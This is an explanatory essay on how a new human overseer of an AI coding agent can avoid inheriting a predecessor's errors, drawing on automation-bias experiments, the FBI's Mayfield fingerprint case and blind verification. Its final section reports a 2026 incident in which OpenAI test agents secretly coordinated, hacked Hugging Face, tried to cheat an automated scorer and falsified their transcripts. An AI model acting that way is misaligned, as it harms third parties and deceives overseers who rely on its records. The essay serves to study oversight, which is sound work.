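Suppose the researchers had asked the participants to write instructions for the next person after the labels were removed. Someone who had absorbed the AI's mistake might have written that samples with slightly more light cells usually come from sick patients. She would have chosen every word herself, so the instructions would have met any definition of a human-only document, but they would still have passed the AI's error on to the next person.

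Who wrote a note and where its beliefs came from are therefore separate problems. A company can control authorship to some extent by giving Ruth an editor without AI features and keeping the editing history. It should not rely on readers to spot violations, because the specialists in Kyoto correctly identified only about 60 per cent of the summaries that physicians had made from AI drafts. Ruth could also get round the rule by asking the agent a question and typing out its answer.

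No rule about writing can control where her beliefs came from. If the company labels her page "written without AI", Daniel may trust her line about the folder warning more than he would trust the same line in an AI draft.

### Four alternatives to a simple ban

Ruth could write her own note before she reads any summary by the agent. Experiments on single decisions support this order. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), people judged from witness statements whether defendants were guilty, with advice from a supposed AI system that was sometimes wrong. The wrong advice reduced their accuracy, particularly when they saw it before making their own judgement. The paper also describes an earlier experiment by Green and Chen, in which people predicted which defendants would miss a court date or be arrested before trial. Those who made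 a prediction, saw an algorithm's estimate and then predicted again were more accurate than those who saw the estimate first or never saw it.

The third tissue experiment of 2023 seems to contradict this. Half its participants classified 40 images alone before the AI labels appeared, and they then misclassified 37 per cent of the critical images, the same share as people who had the labels from the start. But they had practised on other images, while in the experiments that favoured judging first, people committed to a judgement on the same case the AI would advise on. Ruth would therefore need to record her view of a warning before asking the agent about it. Writing her note first at the end of the year would protect what she still remembers, but too late for the folder warning.

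Another option is for Ruth to correct an AI draft, which the hospital studies support for quality and sometimes for speed. However, she would then be approving or changing the AI's judgement instead of forming her own. Agudo and colleagues describe RisCanvi, a system in Catalonia that estimates whether prisoners will reoffend. Officials must confirm or modify each estimate, and they disagree with only 3.2 per cent of them, although only 18 per cent of the prisoners rated as high risk go on to reoffend. The 18 per cent figure covers only the high-risk ratings, so the officials may often be right to agree, but such a low rate of disagreement suggests that many of them rarely question the system.

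The company could also require each claim to link to a log entry. Hartman and colleagues mention that designers can make AI summaries cite their source notes, but they did not test whether this helps the reader. For the timeouts, Ruth could link to the server's restart times. For the folder warning, she would find only the agent's own message, which might make her realise she had never checked it. Links can show where a belief came from, which a ban on AI drafting cannot do. But finding the entries would take Ruth many hours, and someone would still have to read each one and decide whether it supports the claim.

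Finally, Ruth could label what she had checked herself. None of the studies described here tested such labels in a handover, but experiments with warnings give some idea of how readers might respond. In the second tissue experiment of 2026, with 198 participants, a general warning that AI systems make mistakes roughly halved the errors that remained after the help ended. Unwarned participants got 24 or 31 per cent of the critical images wrong, depending on the type of error, and warned participants got 13 or 14 per cent wrong. In the third experiment, the corresponding rates were 24 and 15 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

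Warnings did not help people who wrote with the biased autocomplete, but a warning was effective in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, an experiment in which 2,144 people in the United States discussed economic policy with ChatGPT. The model was less persuasive when participants had read that its training data favoured the opposing party. People may respond better to a warning that gives them a personal reason for distrust, or they may be more alert when openly arguing than when writing.

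The wording of a label may matter too. In the first tissue experiment of 2026, 175 students had help from an AI system that was right about four times in five. Those who read that 20 per cent of its advice was wrong misclassified 13 per cent of the critical images while they had its help, compared with 20 per cent for those who read that 80 per cent was correct and 29 per cent for those who read neither. Vicente and Matute recommend stating the error rate, though their data did not show a reliable difference between the two wordings. If the same is true of handovers, "not checked" beside the folder warning would help Daniel more than a tick beside the timeouts.

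| Rule for the note | Evidence in these studies | Main cost | Likely effect on the folder claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help at all | No direct test in a handover | Forgotten facts and a few hours' work | Ruth writes it herself |
| Ruth writes first, then reads the AI's summary | Tested for single decisions | A few hours' work | Ruth writes it herself |
| Ruth corrects an AI draft | Tested for hospital documents | The agent chooses what to include | Ruth leaves it in |
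| Every claim links to a log entry | No test | Many hours of searching | The link leads only to the agent's message |
| Labels show what Ruth checked | Only indirect evidence, from warnings | Record-keeping all year | "Not checked", if she kept a record |

The company can apply different rules to different parts of the note. The agent can list unfinished changes and the current filter settings, because Daniel can confirm those quickly. Ruth should write her opinions herself before she sees that list. She should also have kept dated entries during the year, which would show Daniel that the folder warning came from the agent and that she never checked it.

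## Forensic examiners who check a match without seeing the first verdict

Daniel could judge some of the agent's past work before learning what Ruth decided about it. In some crime laboratories, a second examiner already checks a colleague's conclusion without knowing what it was. The FBI adopted this practice after a mistake in 2004 that several experienced people failed to catch.

### The fingerprint on the plastic bag

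On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed almost 200 people. Spanish police found a bag of detonators in a stolen van and circulated images of fingerprints from the bag through Interpol. Eight days after the bombings, the FBI concluded that one of the prints belonged to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. Agents watched him around the clock and arrested him on 6 May. A court released him two weeks later, after the Spanish police had matched the print to an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud. The Office of the Inspector General, which investigates failures within the US Department of Justice, including the FBI, published the fullest account of the error in *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006).

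Terry Green, a supervisor in the FBI's fingerprint unit, marked seven features of the print and searched databases covering more than 47 million people. The software produced a list of 20 candidates from the file of criminal arrests, with Mayfield fourth. Green compared the prints on his screen and decided that Mayfield's matched. He then stopped looking at the other candidates on that list, as was normal in the unit.

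FBI rules required a second examiner to verify the match. The head of the unit, Michael Wieners, chose John Massey, a retired examiner with 35 years' experience who was working on contract. Massey knew that Green had already declared a match. He waited to see Mayfield's original inked prints, then agreed. Wieners also looked at the comparison but did not do a full examination. The upper left part of the print did not fit Mayfield's finger and gave Wieners "heartburn from the get-go", but he accepted Green's explanation that that part came from a separate touch. Another manager then did what the unit called a peer review, which only checked that the report had the right format and contents.

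Two more examiners saw the prints informally, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General. One found the comparison too difficult for the time he had. The other saw the print because Green was proud of the match and showed it to him. That examiner noticed several differences and did not believe that the upper left part was a separate touch. He returned the prints without finishing the comparison and may have mentioned his concerns in passing. His doubts were well founded, but nobody at the FBI had asked him for a verdict.

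### Did knowing the verdict cause the error?

The chapter *Office of the Inspector General's Assessment of the Causes* attributes much of the error to an unusual coincidence. Green charted 15 points of agreement between the print and Mayfield's finger, and other FBI examiners later used ten of the same points to identify Daoud. Searching a huge database makes such coincidences more likely, because the software finds the closest resemblance even when the right person is not on file. A fingerprint expert who had investigated 25 to 30 mistaken identifications over 14 years said that all but one had started with a computer search. Similarly, if developers train an AI agent to produce work that reviewers approve, its remaining faults may be the ones that look most like good work.

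Green then compounded the error by reasoning backwards from Mayfield's print. Five of the features he charted do not exist on Daoud's finger, and none of the five was among the seven he had marked before the search. He apparently saw them in Mayfield's print and then found them in blurred parts of the print from the bag.

Experts disagreed about whether the second check failed because Massey knew the first verdict. Several of the seven outside specialists on an FBI panel called the later examinations "tainted" by that knowledge. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General found too little evidence to say so. Massey had declined an interview and left no notes of his reasoning, and several colleagues said that another examiner's opinion would not have swayed him. Wieners admitted that his high regard for Green and Massey had biased him, but he was not the official verifier. The investigators also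 gave weight to the agreement of Kenneth Moses, an independent expert appointed by the court, with the match.

Moses's agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. He did not work for the FBI, so he had no reason to fear contradicting a colleague, but he knew the FBI's conclusion. He later described the point at which his mind "shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification". His opinion therefore cannot show what an examiner who had never heard the FBI's verdict would have decided. However, he was persuaded by eight matching points, more than he had ever seen in prints from two different people, and an examiner working blind might have found them just as persuasive. Hiding a colleague's verdict removes one source of error, but an examiner can still be misled by a close resemblance between two people's prints.

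The unit's general record is more worrying than this single case. The unit had made thousands of identifications since Wieners took charge in 2001, yet he had never had to settle a disagreement between an examiner and a verifier. Perhaps the first examiners were very careful because they knew someone would check their work. The verifiers may also have been catching very few mistakes.

The Spanish police reached the right answer even though they knew the FBI's conclusion. On 13 April they reported that Mayfield's prints did not match. The FBI replied that it was "absolutely confident", without asking for their reasons, and Wieners flew to Madrid to explain the match. The Spanish laboratory agreed to look again, and on 19 May it matched the print to Daoud. The laboratory belonged to a different organisation and eventually had the right man's prints to compare. Either advantage may have mattered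 more than not knowing the FBI's conclusion would have.

By April the FBI examiners had also learned that Mayfield was a Muslim and had represented a convicted terrorist. They had known neither fact when they made the match. These facts had nothing to do with the fingerprint, but they probably helped to prolong the mistake. Wieners conceded that the examiners might have reconsidered the match more sceptically if the suspect had been somebody like the "Maytag Repairman", a harmless character from American advertising.

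### How the FBI hides the first verdict

The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011) describes how verification changed after the Mayfield case. In an ordinary verification, a second examiner repeats the whole examination knowing what the first one concluded. A blind verification is the same except that the second examiner doesn't know that conclusion. Before the Mayfield case, examiners could choose their own verifiers, and if a verifier refused to confirm a match, a supervisor could pick another and leave no record of the refusal. Now supervisors choose every verifier, and the verifier has to document the examination on unmarked photographs.

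The first verdict is hard to hide because the laboratory routinely verifies only matches. A second examiner who is asked to verify a result can therefore infer that a colleague has found a match. An internal review team suggested adding decoys, so that up to a tenth of the blind packages would contain difficult prints that did not match. Wieners and several examiners tried to prepare some and found the work too slow.

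The laboratory settled on a method that uses fewer resources. It uses blind verification mainly in cases where an examiner reached a conclusion about only one print. That conclusion may be a match, an exclusion or an inconclusive result, so the blind examiner cannot assume a match. The supervisor picks someone from another team, who is less likely to have overheard anything about the case, and gives them a clean photograph instead of a screen image from the database search. Examiners told the investigators that they could not guess the first verdict. If the only conclusion is a match, it goes through both ordinary and blind verification.

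All the examiners interviewed for the 2011 review had been involved in at least a few disagreements, whereas in the original investigation their colleagues had described disagreements as extremely unusual. This suggests that examiners had become more willing to disagree, but blind checks may be only part of the reason, because the laboratory had changed its training and record-keeping at the same time. The FBI also said that it had issued no report with a known error by a fingerprint examiner since 2004, but this is less reassuring because a mistake that two examiners both accept may never become known.

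After a disagreement, the two examiners exchange notes and try to agree. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General worried that one might be "talked into" the other's view, and recommended giving the case to new examiners. The FBI kept the discussions, but it now records every dispute and, if the examiners still declare a match afterward, sends it to a blind examiner. Daniel's company could use the same rule. If he objects to a change and a senior teammate persuades him to drop the objection, someone who has heard neither of them would review the change before it goes live.

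### Judging the evidence before the context

A fingerprint examiner has to see the suspect's print at some point, so it can't be hidden from her altogether. Dror, Thompson and colleagues (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, propose controlling the order in which she sees the evidence, with a method called linear sequential unmasking. The examiner first studies the print from the crime scene alone, marks its features and records how confident she is in each, for example with green, yellow and red marks. She then sees the suspect's print. She receives other relevant but potentially biasing information as late as possible. She may revise her first analysis within limits, but she has to document each change.

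Those limits are new. A 2008 version of the method allowed any number of changes as long as the examiner wrote them down. Dror and colleagues object that a written record makes bias easier to see but does not stop it. They suggest capping the number of changes, or letting examiners add features but not delete them. Under a third option, an examiner could freely revise a mark she had called doubtful, but changing one she had called certain would trigger a blind review by a colleague, or the laboratory could forbid it.

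In the Mayfield case, Green's five false features were additions, so a rule against deletions would have allowed all of them. A cap might have caught them, because five is a lot compared with the seven features he had marked before the search. The FBI has chosen a milder rule. Its examiners must finish and document their analysis before they see any suspect's print, and they must mark any feature they first use afterwards on a second photograph. A reviewer can then compare the two photographs.

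In Daniel's job, the agent's explanation plays much the same part as the suspect's print, because it influences what he sees. If he first reads that the release process resets the folder's permissions, he may look at a change that widens access and see nothing wrong. But if he has already written "this gives more users access to the logs, and I am fairly sure it should not", he has to decide whether the explanation answers his objection. To withdraw the objection, he would have to add a second entry with a reason. "The agent said so" would look like a weak reason, so he might check the server.

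### Does the order of information make a difference?

Examiners often object that they need context to do their work properly, and the FBI's managers argued something similar after the Mayfield error. They said that if they had seen the bag itself, the position of three prints would have shown that one hand had left them all in a single grasp. The print that the FBI had matched to Mayfield's left index finger would then have been from a right middle finger. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General was not persuaded, because the prints were some distance apart on the flattened bag, and the Spanish police had connected them only after matching two of them to Daoud.

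Even so, the examiners lacked information that might have helped. Wieners had asked what kind of surface the print came from and how the Spanish police had made it visible. The answers reached the FBI's counterterrorism division on 22 March but apparently never got to the laboratory. Massey knew Green's verdict, which gave him no information about the print, but he didn't know what surface had distorted it.

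Defenders of sequential unmasking reply that it usually delays context rather than withholding it permanently. In *Linear Sequential Unmasking–Expanded (LSU-E)*, Dror and Kukucka (2021) extend the method to expert decisions in general, arguing that people can reach different decisions when they receive the same information in a different order. In the expanded version, an analyst considers how relevant and objective each piece of information is, and how strongly it might bias her, before deciding when to look at it. CSAFE's *A Practical Tool for Information Management in Forensic Decisions* (2025) presents a worksheet for applying the method to real cases in laboratories, and Daniel's company could adapt that worksheet.

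One controlled experiment casts doubt on how much controlling the order of information can reduce bias. In *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy* (2025), Oberlader and Verschuere defend their earlier study of 308 laypeople, who judged how likely a fictional offender was to commit another crime. Everyone used a standard scoring tool. One group saw only the facts that the tool required. A second group saw irrelevant facts before using the tool, and a third saw them afterwards. The irrelevant facts biased final judgements equally whether people saw them before or after scoring.

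Kukucka and Quigley-McBride, who work on the expanded method, replied that the method would have removed irrelevant facts altogether. They also objected that Oberlader and Verschuere told participants the correct score after they used the tool, which does not happen to experts in real cases. Oberlader and Verschuere answered that forensic psychologists often have little guidance on which facts are relevant, so irrelevant ones do get through. They said they revealed the correct score so that all participants would start from the same point. They agreed that researchers should test experts as well as laypeople, and should test the whole method instead of only the order.

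The feedback makes the result more troubling in one way, because participants in the third group had the right score in front of them and irrelevant facts still swayed them. As with Sherif's pairs, Daniel's opinion may still drift after he records an early judgement, though the record itself will not change.

In the experiment, leaving out the irrelevant facts prevented the bias but delaying them did not, so this evidence does not support the claim that order matters more than exclusion. Delaying information works better when it is advice on the question itself, as in Green and Chen's experiment on predicting defendants' behaviour. Mitchell and colleagues also cite research showing that people agree with an AI system's decision more often when they see it before forming their own.

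Daniel needs to know the purpose of a change and the layout of the system from the start. The agent's explanations and Ruth's opinions should wait. During the review, he doesn't need to hear that the year passed without incidents or that the manager is delighted with the agent.

### What a reviewer with different blind spots is worth

A reviewer who has seen none of Ruth's notes will miss things that she would have caught. He can still be the better second check, provided that he misses different faults. Suppose that Ruth misses a share *p*₁ of all faults and the second reviewer misses a share *p*₂. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss *p*₁ × *p*₂ of the faults. Usually they are related, because some faults are hard for everyone and because a reviewer who has read Ruth's reasoning may repeat her errors. The correlation *r* measures how strongly their misses go together, with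 0 meaning that they are unrelated. The share that both miss is then

*p*₁*p*₂ + *r*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for AI overseers. Ruth misses 20 per cent of faults. An informed reviewer, who has her notes, also misses 20 per cent, and the correlation between their misses is 0.5, so 12 per cent of faults get past both of them (0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16). A cold reviewer, who has no notes, misses 35 per cent, but the correlation with Ruth's misses is only 0.1, so 8.9 per cent get past both (0.07 + 0.1 × 0.191).

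The table breaks this down for 100 faults.

| Faults the second reviewer misses | Informed reviewer | Cold reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Among the 20 that Ruth missed | 12 | 8.9 |
| Among the 80 that Ruth caught | 8 | 26.1 |
| In total | 20 | 35 |

The cold reviewer misses many more faults overall, but Ruth had already stopped nearly all of the extra ones. He catches more of the 20 that got past her. At a correlation of 0.1, he could miss up to half of all faults before the two reviewers would be equally useful as a second check.

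Daniel's advantage is more sensitive to the correlation. If he misses 35 per cent, it disappears once *r* rises to about 0.26. The Mayfield print shows how errors could become correlated without any contact between reviewers, since a close enough resemblance can fool people separately. For Daniel, the agent is a more likely cause, because it can give him the same explanation it gave Ruth. A cold review therefore has to leave out the agent's explanations too.

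### When the cold reviewer works alone

The result reverses for new work. Ruth caught 80 of every 100 faults before Daniel saw them, but once she has left, all 100 reach him. If he approves new changes alone, he misses 35 of the 100 without her notes and 20 with them. The calculation supports reviewing Ruth's past decisions without her notes, or adding a second reviewer who hasn't seen the notes to work beside one who has. It does not support replacing her with an uninformed reviewer who works alone.

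Blind checking can also raise more false alarms. Breast screening involves a similar choice. In many programmes two people read each mammogram, and the second may or may not see the first one's opinion. A second reader who works blind may find a cancer that the first one missed, but she may also call back more healthy women if one reader is enough for a callback. A fair comparison has to count both outcomes.

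The same applies to Ruth's billing code. Suppose the agent proposed 1,000 changes in a year and 50 contained a fault. Ruth stopped 40 of those and approved the other ten, along with all 950 sound changes. With the miss rates used above, an informed reviewer who rechecked everything would find four of the ten, and a cold reviewer would find between five and six. If the informed reviewer wrongly objects to 2 per cent of the sound changes and the cold reviewer to 8 per cent, they raise 19 and 76 false alarms respectively. The cold reviewer therefore raises about 37 more false alarms for each additional fault found. That is too many if a billing fault takes a few minutes to repair, but the company might gladly accept them if a fault could expose customers' bank details.

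Many of Daniel's objections will come from ignorance, and a line in Ruth's notes may settle each one quickly once he has recorded his view.

### A cold review for an incoming overseer

Daniel could do this in his first two weeks while Ruth, or another informed overseer, keeps approving new changes. Someone other than Ruth and the agent should choose which past decisions he judges. A random tenth of the 960 changes she approved would contain only one of the ten missed faults on average, and he would have little better than an even chance of noticing it. The sample should therefore include more of the changes that carried a warning, affected sensitive parts of the code or went through unusually fast.

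The sample should also include some changes that Ruth rejected and a few planted faults, so that Daniel cannot assume she approved everything he sees. The company would have to show him each change as it stood when Ruth reviewed it, because the current code would reveal whether she had approved it. Sixty changes at 20 minutes each would take 20 hours, a quarter of his first two weeks.

For each change, he would write a verdict, a reason and his confidence, then receive the rest of the information in a fixed order. His record for a change with a folder warning might look like this.

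| What Daniel has just seen | What he records |
|---|---|
| The change, its purpose and the unfiltered warnings | Reject. It gives more users access to the log folder. Fairly sure. |
| The agent's explanation | Still reject. It says the release process resets permissions, but I have seen no proof. |
| Ruth's decision and notes | Unsure. She approved it and calls the warning harmless, but records no check. |
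| The permissions on a live server | Reject. The release process no longer resets them. |

By the third entry, Daniel's confidence has dropped, although he has learned nothing new about the folder, only that a respected colleague was not worried. If he had approved the change then, the record would have shown that her opinion, not evidence, had changed his mind. Following Dror and colleagues, the company could send any reversal of a confident verdict to another cold reviewer, unless Daniel can point to a fact that justifies it.

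Someone outside the team should read the finished record, because Daniel will soon have to get on with his colleagues. Most of his disagreements with Ruth may turn out to be beginner's mistakes, so a disagreement alone does not show that she was wrong. The useful disagreements are the ones that her notes cannot resolve.

The company could also start to replace the invented miss rates with real ones by planting the same faults in Ruth's last month and in Daniel's sample, then counting how many each of them missed and how many both did. With 40 planted faults in a single handover, both reviewers would miss about five under the illustrative figures if Daniel had read the notes, and between three and four if he had not. That difference could easily be due to chance, so the company would need to pool results from many handovers to learn whether cold reviewers miss different faults from the people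 they replace.

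## Outside investigators reading raw agent logs after the Hugging Face attack

The cold review proposed for Daniel assumes that a newcomer can understand raw logs. In the summer of 2026, three outside researchers attempted something similar on a far larger scale when they examined records of the Hugging Face attack, which AI agents at OpenAI had carried out. They were investigating a known incident rather than taking over someone's job, but like Daniel, they had to work out what AI agents had done without having been there.

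### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could break into software, using a collection of tests called ExploitGym. In each test, an agent has to retrieve hidden data from a program by using one specified flaw. An estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the programs were impossible to break into that way. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, mostly about how to cheat. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack escalated on 11 July, and two days later Hugging Face shut out the agents that were still running. OpenAI learned of the breach a week after it happened, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI says the main culprit was an internal research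 prototype it had never intended to release.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe how they studied the attack. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They could ask OpenAI for records but could not search its systems themselves. They also could not question the prototype, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. Nine OpenAI researchers explained how the company had put the records together and gave their impressions of the agents. OpenAI did not pay the investigators, but it let them use about $400,000 worth of its AI services for free.

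The investigators planned one visit but made three. The records consisted of transcripts, each containing one agent's reasoning and actions, and entries from the main message board the agents had set up.

| Visit | Records available | Main change in what they knew |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 transcripts, then 200 more; the full message board arrived late on the last day | Too little time with the full board to draw confident conclusions |
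| 5–6 August | The same transcripts and the full board | Most of the attack was missing from the transcripts |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 transcripts and the full board | They could trace nearly every message to its writer, and they found falsified records |

OpenAI had chosen the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in. To see how much these left out, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the board. Fifteen concerned the attack, and the investigators could find the writers of only three of these in the transcripts. OpenAI ran a larger check and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of the activity. For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler rule and supplied the ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the board's address. When the investigators repeated their check, they traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action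 that had produced them and found a likely writer for nearly all the rest.

Daniel could use the same check before he relies on his agent's logs. He could pick 100 changes at random from the history of the billing code, which the company keeps separately, and see whether the logs contain the work that produced each one. If someone has given him only the logs that looked relevant, many of the changes will have no matching log.

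### What the records added to earlier accounts

Most of the agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues found that these agents were not after solutions to the tests, the motive reported earlier in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had already worked out the correct answer to any task. They held back from submitting it because they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had cheated.

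The evidence for this motive comes largely from an AI model that classified the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labeled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or records of other agents' attempts. It labeled the scorer as the main motive for about 60 and the solutions or records as the main motive for about 30. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully and thought the two motives were often hard to tell apart. The earlier account was therefore incomplete but not entirely wrong.

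As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI never switched on the check that the agents feared, so agents could have submitted their answers and received full marks. The idea of the check came from a paper about ExploitGym, and agents repeated it to one another as fact.

One of them did so in a handover. About ten hours after starting the board, its founder met a newcomer with the same task and a much larger computing budget. The founder sent it a file of findings and said the known answers were unusable because the scorer was strict. The newcomer noted that it did not need to inspect one piece of code because the founder already had. It then organised hundreds of other agents, largely to find ways around the scorer. The file saved the newcomer some work but came with a false assumption that shaped days of effort. Ruth's note could do the same for Daniel. The comparison is imperfect because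 the newcomer might have read the same paper and reached the same conclusion without help.

Another episode suggests that erasing the billing agent's memory might leave its habits intact. Agents had used an earlier message board in June. On 6 July OpenAI replaced the software that hosted it, which by OpenAI's account deleted every message. Two days later, new agents were leaving each other messages again. The agent that started the main board hadn't seen a different one that others had started five hours earlier, so agents invented the practice at least twice without notes to copy. OpenAI researchers said that these models had tended to improvise message boards since at least May.

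The investigators also found that agents had falsified records in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined, at least 96 in all. They discovered this only on their third visit, after an earlier search for deception had missed it. OpenAI researchers had told them that the company's own search for severe deception was unfinished and had so far found nothing notable. The falsifications were small tests, which might not have counted as severe.

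The investigators don't know why a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July. They also don't know how most agents finally tried to cheat, or how much the cooperation helped them. They had agreed not to investigate how training had produced the behaviour.

This is a single investigation without a comparison group, so it cannot show that newcomers see more than insiders do. The investigators had also heard the impressions of OpenAI's researchers, so they didn't come to the logs entirely fresh. According to Fortune, OpenAI had itself disclosed the secret message board in a talk on 5 August, before the outside report appeared. The outsiders' clearest contribution was to keep testing whether their records were complete, which led OpenAI to supply the larger set.

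### Who set the terms

OpenAI chose the dates the investigation would cover, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts came from 7 July or later. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions to examine, including which models had taken part, how they had reasoned and whether they had concealed anything. The agreement left out earlier incidents during training, a later breach of OpenAI's own systems, whether the company's safeguards had worked, and whether the attack was part of a wider pattern.

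OpenAI could also remove any information that was not already public from the published report. The private version had more than 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 of these in the published version, and the investigators had to paraphrase some of the others. It also withheld the exact lengths of the transcripts and details of how it had trained the prototype. The investigators kept the right to say at the top of the report whether they thought an important cut had gone unmentioned, and they wrote that none had.

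Some readers argued that the investigation should not be called independent, because a company that chooses the dates, edits the text and decides whom to invite next time has too much power over what outsiders write. One wanted the investigators to have the access and editorial freedom that American air-accident investigators have. Another pointed out that they had seen only one transcript from before OpenAI deleted the June messages. In that transcript, an agent finds a message board that others are already using, so the cooperation had started before the period that the investigators could study properly. This critic thought the investigators should have demanded the earlier records and withdrawn if OpenAI refused. Others answered that OpenAI had twice invited the team back and provided more data.

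The investigators, Wijk and colleagues, concede part of the criticism. They write that they knew a report could discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and editing decisions. They still stand by their conclusions and call the exercise an excellent precedent.

The terms probably limited what the investigators could ask more than they distorted the findings. The published report includes much that is unflattering to OpenAI, such as evidence that the company's first selection of transcripts had missed most of the attack. But it doesn't address whether OpenAI's staff should have noticed the agents sooner, and that omission shouldn't reassure readers. In a rotation, the same problem would arise if Ruth's manager decided which months Daniel could examine and edited his findings. Daniel also depends on that manager for his job, whereas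 the investigators worked for other organisations. They still needed OpenAI's permission to return, and companies' pledges to host outside evaluators may or may not remove that weakness.

### Too much to read

A successor who receives raw logs instead of notes must first find time to read them. Wijk and colleagues say that transcripts often ran to many millions of tokens, which are fragments of text averaging about three-quarters of an English word. The exact lengths are secret, so the estimate below assumes a deliberately low one million tokens, or 750,000 words, per transcript. It also assumes 25 words per message and a reading speed of 250 words a minute.

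| Records | Words | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| 63,000 messages, not counting files | 1.6 million | 105 hours |
| One transcript | 750,000 | 50 hours |
| 1,300 transcripts | 975 million | 65,000 hours |

One person could read the messages in under three weeks. Reading the transcripts would take more than 32 years at 2,000 hours a year, and longer in practice, because much of the text is computer code and cryptic shorthand. If the three investigators had each read for 12 hours a day on all six days, they would have finished about four transcripts.

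They could sample instead, and at first they often examined only 10 to 30 transcripts at random. This works for common behaviour but is unreliable for rare behaviour. If 7 per cent of transcripts contain a falsified record, a random sample of 30 has an 89 per cent chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.93³⁰). But a search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that had considered alerting a human to what was going on, and none that did. With three such agents among 1,300, a sample of 30 would include one only about 7 per cent of the time, and somebody would still have to spot a few lines in 750,000 words.

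The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, do most of the reading. By the third visit, OpenAI allowed them to process 400 million tokens a minute, enough in principle to run all 1,300 transcripts through the model in under four minutes at the length assumed here. They used it to search every transcript for twelve kinds of behaviour, then read selected passages themselves. The model wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, and for three of the twelve searches the investigators did not have time to read and use much of its output.

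The model also left a large amount of data out of a draft chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators believe that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but no person could have covered the material in six days.

A subtler problem was that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project, with a description that made it sound harmless. The model's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators had a second copy of the model review the episode, it suggested that the first copy had overstated how worrying the behaviour was, because the other agents on the board had approved it.

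GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, accounting for about 5 per cent of the agents. The investigators did not catch it lying to them, but they could not rule out that it had. Daniel would run a similar risk if he asked the billing agent to summarise its own logs. A model from another developer might be less likely to favour the agent, though the investigators did not test this.

His own reading problem is smaller but still serious. Suppose the full log of each change takes an hour to read. Reading the logs for all 960 changes Ruth approved would then take half a working year, and reading those for the 60 in his cold review would take 60 hours instead of the 20 planned. He could judge those 60 from the changes themselves, then read the full logs only for the ones where he and Ruth disagree and a few others chosen at random. If that came to fifteen logs, they would take him about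 two days.

### Logs that the agents could alter

Because agents falsified some records, a successor may not be able to trust what he reads. All the cases the investigators found were easy to recognise once they knew what to look for. The 7 per cent is a minimum, because more careful falsification would be harder to detect and the automated search missed at least one case they already knew about. They expect the true share to be somewhat higher. They doubt that agents were falsifying records without leaving any trace, because the investigators would then expect to have found some attempts of intermediate skill.

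At least a fifth of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, or about half under a looser definition. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents said they wanted to deceive the automated scorer, not people. But a human investigator reads the same transcript the scorer would have read, so this aim makes the record little more trustworthy. The agents were interested in falsifying records because they believed someone or something would check them. A company that tells its agent a new overseer will study the logs should therefore consider whether the agent can change them.

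Some agents also tried to alter the record of their earlier actions. The investigators found no sign that any had succeeded by 13 July, and OpenAI had kept the transcripts separately from the logs that agents could easily reach. They are less sure about the period after that, because OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, and by 19 July agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held it. A copy made on 13 July would have removed most of this doubt. The investigators still think it unlikely that agents changed the messages in any important way, because agents had little reason to and earlier attempts had failed.

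Most of the transcripts also had small, innocent gaps, often because part of the record disappeared when the agent's working environment restarted. Individual actions had no timestamps, so the investigators estimated their times from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. In a test on about 139,000 known times, half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds, but the worst was off by nine hours. An error that large could reverse the apparent order of two events and make an effect look like the cause.

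The company has to protect the logs from the day Ruth starts, because Daniel will need to examine the year before the handover. It should immediately copy each entry, with the time, to a system that neither the agent nor Ruth can edit. A protected log can still contain false entries if the agent controls what goes into it, so Daniel should compare some entries with other evidence, such as the folder's permissions on a live server.

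### Words that only insiders understand

An authentic and complete log can still mislead someone who doesn't know the system that produced it. The agents wrote to each other in compressed strings of abbreviations, task numbers and invented terms. Like the drawings that groups developed in Caldwell and Smith's experiment, these messages made sense mainly to those who had taken part. For their first two visits, the investigators thought that a term used throughout the board referred to a phase of some large project, and they learned on the third that it was an agent's name. They quote a few phrases they never deciphered.

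Once the investigators had nearly all the transcripts, they could solve some of these problems by looking up what an agent had been doing when it wrote a message and how others had reacted. Their understanding of the attack changed so much that they substantially rewrote the report after each return visit. A successor should expect his first reading of unfamiliar logs to be wrong in places, and should date his conclusions so that he can revise them later.

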